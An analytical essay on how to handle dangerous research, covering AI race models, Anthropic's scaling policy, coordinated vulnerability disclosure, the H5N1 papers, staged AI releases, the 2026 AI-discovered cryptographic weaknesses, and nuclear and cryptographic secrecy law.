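*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine how far competition erodes care. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

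A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth e times the safety level, which is how much the team prefers its own attempt to a rival's equally safe one. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en),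 so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the most capable team possible is ahead of the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain from dropping all its precautions. Their formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

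| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 3 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because each has to beat more competitors. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

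More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that discover they are close each have a reason to take fewer precautions than the other. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous condition, though it can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, but noted that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

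When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. This gives some support to the idea that careful developers should lead, but safety depends on the size of the lead. A careful newcomer who catches up with the leader could make the race more dangerous by removing the lead that allowed those precautions.

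All the teams in the model have the same preferences, so differences in how much risk they take come only from their circumstances. A team that refused to lower its safety level would lose to any less careful team with a higher score. It could win safely only if it were capable enough to make up for the time it spent on precautions. Anyone who expects a conscientious developer to lead therefore needs to explain where that extra capability will come from.

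In the model, fear of what a rival might do with a working AI is also a form of enmity, and higher enmity leads every team to take fewer precautions. A developer that enters the race because it distrusts its rivals therefore brings the attitude that makes teams cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

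These results describe a very simple race that happens once, whereas real developers release many systems and can learn from small failures. The model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes the disaster hurts all the firms equally. If the winner could shift part of the damage onto outsiders, it would have less reason to be careful. In a later model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first mover gains so much that players deploy their systems early however large the shared catastrophe would be.

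### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds some of the most capable AI systems while warning that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, explains why the company would not stop alone. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong protections, the company argued, everyone could end up in more danger. The least careful companies would then decide how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research or use their position to benefit the public. On this account, staying at the frontier lets a careful company do that research and influence how others behave.

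According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what several developers do and none of them can control it alone. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did.

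Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its internal AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and public risk reports reviewed by outside experts. It says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

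Anthropic also made some commitments that apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times, and the July version still included an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

This argument depends more on influencing other developers than on displacing them. It assumes that the others will carry on, and Anthropic did not claim that its own participation would keep any careless developer out of the field. By the break-even calculation, a careful company that stays in such a race adds its own risk to theirs, so it has to reduce their risk by more than it adds. Anthropic says it will try to do this by setting an example, solving technical problems, and arguing for better practices in industry groups and with governments.

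There is some evidence for this kind of influence. GovAI reports that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have been a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company that builds frontier models may well have more credibility with legislators than one that has stopped building them. But it is hard to know how much these laws reduce the risk, or whether people outside the leading companies would have brought legislators the same ideas.

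The claim that a lone pause would make things worse was also a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it described had not yet arisen, though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. The effect would depend on how long a pause lasted and how far ahead the company was. A developer with a six-month lead would lose very little influence by halting for a month, but might lose nearly all of it by halting for two years. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to continue, which is a reason to want evidence from people who do not share them, although these motives do not make its argument wrong.

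### Every entrant can say the same

A developer can justify its work by pointing to worse rivals, but those rivals can use the same argument. Glover saw this difficulty in the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", which even a gas chamber attendant could truthfully give. If several laboratories reason this way, each can enter the field to protect the world from the others.

Suppose three laboratories are equally careful, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Each believes that it is the careful one and that, if it abstains, a less careful group with a 30% chance of causing a disaster is 80% likely to go ahead. All three calculate that abstaining would leave a 24% risk and taking part would reduce it to 10%. So they all enter, none displaces another, and the real risk of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Had they known they were equally careful, each would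 have put r/s, the ratio of its own risk to its rival's, at 1, and none could have claimed that taking part made the work safer.

The best reply is that an argument can be sound for one person even though others misuse it. If George really is less zealous than his rival, and really would keep the rival out of the post, George's argument holds even if the rival could make the same one. The break-even condition gives different results for different companies. A reckless company that claims to be careful has the wrong value for r, and a company that cannot displace or influence anyone fails the condition whatever its intentions.

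This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one, because developers estimate these values for themselves. A company's founders know their own intentions better than their competitors' and are likely to give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Glover's suggestion that people should sometimes keep such reasoning quiet doesn't help a company, which has to explain itself to staff, investors and governments. A competitor can then give the same explanation without taking the same precautions.

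The argument for taking part also easily becomes an argument for speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that a government or other actor should try to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else, partly because others are racing or soon will be. An actor who accepts this view should avoid rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work, unless there are strong reasons to accept them. But such limits may be what made it more careful than its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in a nation's self-interest and that the same objections undermine the moral case for it.

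A careful entrant can answer the suspicion by accepting limits that a careless one would refuse. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was such a limit, because it might cost the company money and outsiders could compare the company's conduct with it. Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more information about its models, and independent reviewers may find mistakes that the company missed. But a report doesn't oblige a developer to stop, and Anthropic describes the public goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

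## The case for controlled publication

A careful developer who takes part in dangerous research still has to decide what to publish. Supporters of controlled publication accept much of the transfer claim, since they expect others to reach the same result eventually, but they argue that it matters who learns of a danger first. If the people who can fix a weakness hear about it a few months before those who would exploit it, they can use that time to repair it, and the secret has to last only until the repairs are done.

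Suppose a flaw in a widely used program takes 60 days to repair, and attackers need 10 days to turn a published description into a working attack. If the finder publishes at once, users are at risk for 50 days. If the finder tells only the program's makers, users are at risk only if an attacker independently develops a working attack before the repair. If there is a 10% chance of that, equally likely on any of the 60 days, the average exposure is about three days (0.1 × 30). The benefit shrinks as repairs get slower or independent rediscovery becomes more likely, and if no repair is possible, waiting only postpones the harm.

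### What to hold back

Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards helps authors decide what to cut from a publication. An author can remove a blueprint and publish the rest, but cutting details does much less when a capable reader can work from the general idea alone.

Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact or idea, even one that is already public. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm, and experts who visibly worry about one of them shorten that search. In the water-pump example, the laboratory might announce that one make of controller has a serious flaw but withhold the details. That would remove the data hazard, but criminals would know which controller to buy and take apart.

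Bostrom did not conclude that people should generally keep dangerous information secret. He suggested that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry might itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of seeking and reporting the truth. On that view, redacting a paper harms those norms as well as withholding information, and a short delay is easier to justify than a permanent cut.

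### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer security has the most settled form of controlled publication, which its practitioners call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually has four steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker of the product, with enough detail to reproduce it. If many companies use the same code, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
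2. The finder sets a date for publishing the details, whether or not the maker has repaired the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center's default is 45.
3. The maker confirms the flaw, writes and tests a repair, and sends it to users.
4. The finder publishes. If the maker has met Project Zero's deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair.

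The deadline matters because makers can benefit from silence. Repairs cost money and public flaws are embarrassing, so a company that controlled the timing might delay both the repair and the disclosure for years. With a deadline, the company has to repair the flaw in time to keep it from being published unrepaired.

Releasing the repair reveals part of the secret, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed. Users who update late are then at risk before the finder has published anything. Some researchers reject the arrangement and prefer full disclosure, which means publishing everything immediately.

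Choosing the recipient is easy when only the company that makes the product can fix it, but much harder when the possible defenders include hundreds of laboratories in dozens of countries, as a dispute over influenza research showed.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The US government had helped fund both projects and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts.

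In December 2011 the government announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone with harmful intentions repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government set up a way for scientists with a genuine need to get the missing material.

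Nobody had such a system ready. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, vet them, and stop them from passing the details on. Freedom-of-information and export-control laws complicated this. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

In February 2012 WHO brought together 22 people, mostly influenza researchers and officials. They concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing partial ones. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and a redacted paper would have omitted them.

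The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It considered revised manuscripts, heard from both scientists, and received a confidential briefing. The members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. They said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case for using the results in surveillance. They also thought that international cooperation on influenza depended on sharing information freely. The government had just issued a new policy for overseeing research of this kind.

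*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to the government that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce that result.

The board reversed its recommendation partly because of some new evidence. But the option it had first recommended, partial publication with private access to the rest, had also turned out to be unavailable, which left full publication or none. Coordinated disclosure works when there is an identifiable repair with an end date, and this case had no such repair. Better surveillance and vaccines might have taken many years, and too many people were working on them to share a secret safely.

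The redaction would also have protected less than it seemed to. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions, which newspapers had already reported around the world. By Wiener's argument, a capable group that knew the experiments had succeeded was already partway to repeating them. The missing details would still have hindered less skilled people.

### Staged and restricted AI releases

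OpenAI tried a timed release with GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text in the same style. In February 2019 it announced the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, citing worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study how convincing the output was and how extremists might adapt the model.

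By November other groups had built similar models, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Critics suspected in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, but they could not test the full model to find out. Releasing the model in stages did have a clear advantage, because OpenAI could learn from a small version before giving up control of a larger one.

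Structured access allows finer control than staged release, because different customers can receive different capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic used it for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave only selected organisations access, so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had comparable tools. In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access.

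These restrictions apply the logic of coordinated disclosure to a tool that finds flaws rather than to a single flaw. A defender who uses the tool may discover hundreds of flaws, and someone then has to report, repair and publish each one. A restricted release gives defenders more time, but how much that helps depends on how much work the software's maintainers can handle. A bank with a security department can make good use of six months, while two volunteers who maintain a free program the bank relies on may not get through the reports.

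The developer also picks the recipients and decides when the restriction ends. It gives up sales by withholding a model, which suggests it takes the danger seriously. But it may gain publicity, grateful customers and influence with governments, and unlike a software maker, it faces no deadline set by an outside party.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

At the end of 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with dangerous results that their own models had helped produce. The results concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a computer check who it is communicating with. Two sets of findings became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

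On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum methods encrypt and digitally sign data in ways that should resist both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. According to the company's announcement, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the main result was an algorithm for attacking some of the mathematical problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm needs a quantum computer and beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks.

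Anthropic had first shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which found that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and advised everyone to continue adopting them. The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in a different, "unstructured" type of lattice. The company then published the most important papers and proofs in full so that others could check them. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that the result was harmless and had never needed secrecy, and that withholding it for weeks had caused unnecessary panic.

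The other findings are still secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. A US official confirmed that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

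The NSA issued two statements that day. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that in one, issued alone, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". But in the other, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

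Both statements can be true, because an attack may be too slow or too narrow to endanger ordinary users this year and still be a good reason to replace a system whose secrets must be kept for decades. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, so the operator of a military network has to worry now about attacks that may become practical in 2035. The joint statement addressed a wider audience. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies based their assessment on discussions with the technology companies involved and did not identify the affected systems.

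Later that day eight companies backed the government's guidance in a joint statement and offered to help organisations and governments adopt the post-quantum standards. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was blunter on social media, writing that the company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details.

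The result was confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), an Axios report of 5 December, described even cybersecurity experts as struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply while cybersecurity shares rose. On the same day OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had coordinated with the government, partly to calm these fears.

In that statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly reported them to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They wrote that they were "not publishing our methods or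 exact discovery timelines".

This is close to coordinated disclosure, with a private report, an assessment, a public warning and a repair, which here is new cryptography. Software makers can often send out a patch in weeks, but replacing cryptography means changing websites, phones, payment systems and long-lived hardware worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The companies have announced no date for publishing their methods, and if they wait until almost everyone has moved, they will have to keep those methods secret for years.

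They may even have reason to wait longer. New cryptography protects future messages, but not the encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. While an effective method of breaking the encryption stays secret, some of that data stays unreadable, and much of it loses value with age. But this argument has no obvious end date, so it could be used to justify permanent secrecy rather than a delay.

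### What announcing a weakness gives away

The NSA did not identify the vulnerable algorithms, but outsiders had a strong candidate within two days. Its accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for government use. Matishak and Martin note that some of these methods are common on websites and in software signing, and that the NSA did not claim anyone had broken them. According to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, a Reuters report, experts searched the agency's statement for clues, and several pointed to P-256, a widely used standard based on elliptic curves that the NSA had dropped from its recommendations in 2015.

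The browser makers' response strengthened the suspicion. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so anyone who broke such a key could impersonate many sites at once. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also began to move away from P-256. These changes do not prove that P-256 is the weak system. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that nothing in the browser makers' actions indicated that they believed P-256 could be broken in practice.

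Google could hardly have made this change quietly. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimated that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web came from an authority that the new rule covers. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) gives a similar share for new certificates, 173.2 million of the 629.3 million issued in November. Dozens of authorities and a huge number of website operators had to know which keys to replace, so attackers would have found out too.

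A warning therefore has to tell defenders where a weakness is, in as much detail as they need to act, but it doesn't have to reveal the method. For a bug in a program, the location may be most of what an attacker needs to know. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers released a coordinated repair on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference in August. One of them guessed the essentials, and the details were online by 21 July, 13 days after the announcement. Many operators had installed the repair by then.

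A new mathematical attack should be harder to reconstruct, since cryptographers have studied elliptic curves for decades and already knew that a better attack would be valuable. In December they learned that one may exist. Infobae reports that Mozilla understood there had been a substantial advance in "classical" cryptanalysis, meaning attacks that run on ordinary computers, against at least one system. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that two companies had succeeded separately, both using AI models. A rival now has good reason to try its own best model on the same problems and to keep trying after early failures.

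This probably explains why the companies withheld their timelines as well as their methods. If a rival knew that a model had found a weakness in a week, it could estimate what a search would cost and whether it could afford one. If it knew the search had taken a year, it might give up, or it might know not to stop after a month. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too and is a reason to hurry with the repairs. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

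A small disclosure can reveal more than its author expects. Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had received a briefing, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and he could later have used it to prove he had known the title. But he had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anyone could test guesses against the code. According to thezvi, someone recovered the title by the next morning.

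Even the existence of a review can be informative. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group strengthened the rumours it was meant to calm, because people took the gathering of so many eminent cryptographers as a sign of catastrophe. She concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But waiting works best before rumours start, and speculation about hidden discoveries at AI companies was already widespread in late November.

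Routine announcements can reduce this problem. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing its private reports. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the product and its maker and gives the deadline. It does this for every flaw, minor or serious, so an announcement reveals little about the danger. AI companies could likewise report regularly on which cryptographic systems they had tested, although a sudden gap in the reports would attract attention.

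### Who learns the secret and who can check it

The December disclosures reached only some defenders. Cloudflare received a briefing, but Mozilla stated that nobody had shared the findings with it, even though its browser depends on the same certificates as Google's. Mozilla had to plan its repairs from public hints. There may have been good reasons to keep the group small, because each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. But neither the companies nor the government published criteria for choosing recipients, so Mozilla could not know whether anyone had considered including it.

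Members of the group can also profit. People who knew of the warning in advance could have anticipated the fall in cryptocurrencies and the rise in cybersecurity shares. Several companies that endorsed the guidance sell cloud and security services to organisations making the change, and an AI company benefits when customers hear that its models can find weaknesses that human experts missed. But OpenAI and Anthropic also took on an expensive early migration of their own systems and added safeguards to their commercial models against helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These steps count against the suspicion that the warning was mainly publicity, though they don't show that the companies withheld the right amount.

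The published lattice result shows how useful outside checking can be. Rumours had suggested a disaster, but independent cryptographers who had read the drafts could explain within hours of publication why there was none. Nobody outside the group given access to the secret findings can check them in this way. A second government has provided some confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the discovery as new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His agency has expertise and no product to sell, but it works closely with the NSA, and the public still has to take both agencies' word for how serious the weakness is.

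A company that can break a real system can sometimes prove it without revealing the method, by solving a public, unsolved test problem and publishing only the answer. This would not work for a weakness that makes an attack easier but still impractical, which may be the case here. The review group made a more modest proposal, urging AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each. That would help outsiders decide which systems to trust, even without the details of a successful attack.

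Another dispute is whether control should extend from publication to the research itself. The *New York Times* and *Financial Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to the summary of these reports in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), any further work was to take place in a small, separate team coordinating closely with the agency. As of 4 December, when Cornelißen wrote, neither the NSA nor the two companies had confirmed or denied the request. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), objects to slowing the work. Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure where defenders need time, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery, arguing that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within national borders or a few laboratories.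 She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their own statement. Agence France-Presse, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as an apparent sign that their testing would continue. If it does, each new weakness they find and keep secret gives thieves more to steal. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises this risk, noting that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hackers. A spy who copied the methods could use them against every system that had not yet moved, and the defenders might not know.

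## The case for classified research

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to keep their cryptographic discoveries secret after consulting the government. A state can go further by enforcing secrecy through law. It can carry out dangerous research in its own laboratories or under contract, admit only people it has vetted, and prosecute anyone who leaks information.

Supporters of classified research think it is a better answer than abstention to the claim that suppressing dangerous research hands it to the least scrupulous. A country that refuses to study a weapon may later face a rival that has one, and it won't know what signs to look for or how to defend itself. It can learn both by doing the research in secret, and its rival will still have to do its own. It can also publish the results later if that seems wise.

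A law also binds people who would not stay silent by choice, at least inside the country that passes it, while a single unwilling group can defeat a voluntary agreement. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the physicist Leo Szilard began in February 1939 to ask colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on uranium fission, because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. The editors of the main journals and most of the American and British researchers were receptive, but the plan failed that year because some Americans disagreed and Szilard had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. American physicists did not set up a review of fission papers until June 1940.

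The argument assumes that the state will use the capability more responsibly than whoever would otherwise have it. Wiener did not believe it would, and he refused to help his own country's "irresponsible militarists".

### Secret from the moment of creation

The US Army ran the wartime atomic bomb project under a rule that each person should know only what their job required. After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, introduced in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist writes that the two proved hard to separate, and that news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, restricted nearly all information about atomic energy.

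The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power. Most other information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it. Officials therefore call it "born classified", and the government decides only whether to release it.

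Privately owned information can also be Restricted Data. A chemist who used her own money to find a cheaper way of enriching uranium would have produced Restricted Data as soon as she wrote the method down, even if no official knew about her work. Under the 1946 Act, a court could sentence someone to death for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category, and the definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* still covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified.

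The reason for secrecy from birth is that a discovery might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled until an official has read it. When secrecy is the default, a slow or mistaken official keeps something harmless locked up for a while, whereas under a default of openness one unreviewed paper could give away a weapon for good. But most research is not that dangerous, and a default of secrecy puts the burden on whoever wants to release it. According to Quist, officials gave little thought to the principles behind these decisions until they began to consider releasing some of the information, near the end of the war.

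The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), describes a system of nuclear secrecy that was never as settled as the law suggests. Within a week of Hiroshima, the army published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, partly to show scientists what they could discuss and so protect everything else. Physicists, legislators and officials continued to argue about what should stay secret, and the growth of civilian nuclear power repeatedly moved the boundary.

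### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the Act against Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who was preparing an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland thought secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons and wanted to show how little it protected. Without access to classified documents, he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from encyclopedias, published articles, tours of weapons factories and interviews with scientists. An academic who saw a draft sent it to the Department of Energy.

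According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials then told the magazine that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it without that data. Erwin Knoll, the editor, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily find what they called perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine rejected the offer. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and later that month he decided to grant a preliminary injunction, which would last while the case continued.

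In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But it contained ideas he could not find in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe had stated in an affidavit that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He pointed out that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a seemingly elementary feature of chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year.

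The magazine said that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb sooner or later. Warren replied that time itself can be very important. About 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the bomb. The best argument for secrecy about a technology that others will eventually develop is that a ten-year delay may still be worth having.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". The comparison is incomplete without an estimate of how likely each outcome is. A tiny chance of catastrophe can outweigh a certain loss of liberty, but a judge who considers only the worst possible result could ban almost any detailed article about nuclear weapons.

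The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. In a talk that MPR (1979), a public radio network in Minnesota, recorded that June, Knoll described how Joe Manning of the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons, without contacting the magazine. The court order barred Knoll from saying whether Manning's article was accurate, though the magazine used it as evidence in its appeal.

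*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, explains how the case collapsed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published his letter and several others threatened to. The government gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

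Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether the Act can silence a private citizen who works from public sources. By suing, the government had also told everyone that Morland's article was worth suppressing, which prompted others to look for the same facts.

Still, the Morland case is weaker evidence against secrecy than it seems. Morland wrote a quarter of a century after the first test and drew on facts that officials had released one at a time. There is no public evidence that his article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. He showed that an outsider could reconstruct the idea, but a government that wanted the weapon also needed materials, factories and experienced engineers. Secrecy about those may have kept slowing other countries after the idea became public.

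According to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The federation thought the parties should negotiate rather than go to court. The NSA was already trying a similar approach with cryptographers.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Congress never made cryptography research secret by default, so the NSA had less power to restrict it when university researchers took up the subject. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Britain's GCHQ had discovered it earlier and kept it secret. The NSA feared that open research would help foreign governments protect their messages and would reveal weaknesses in American codes.

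In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the new work, to warn that sending cryptography papers abroad without a licence might violate arms export regulations. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later agreed. The letter still led Hellman to present papers at a conference that October that two of his students had been due to read, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

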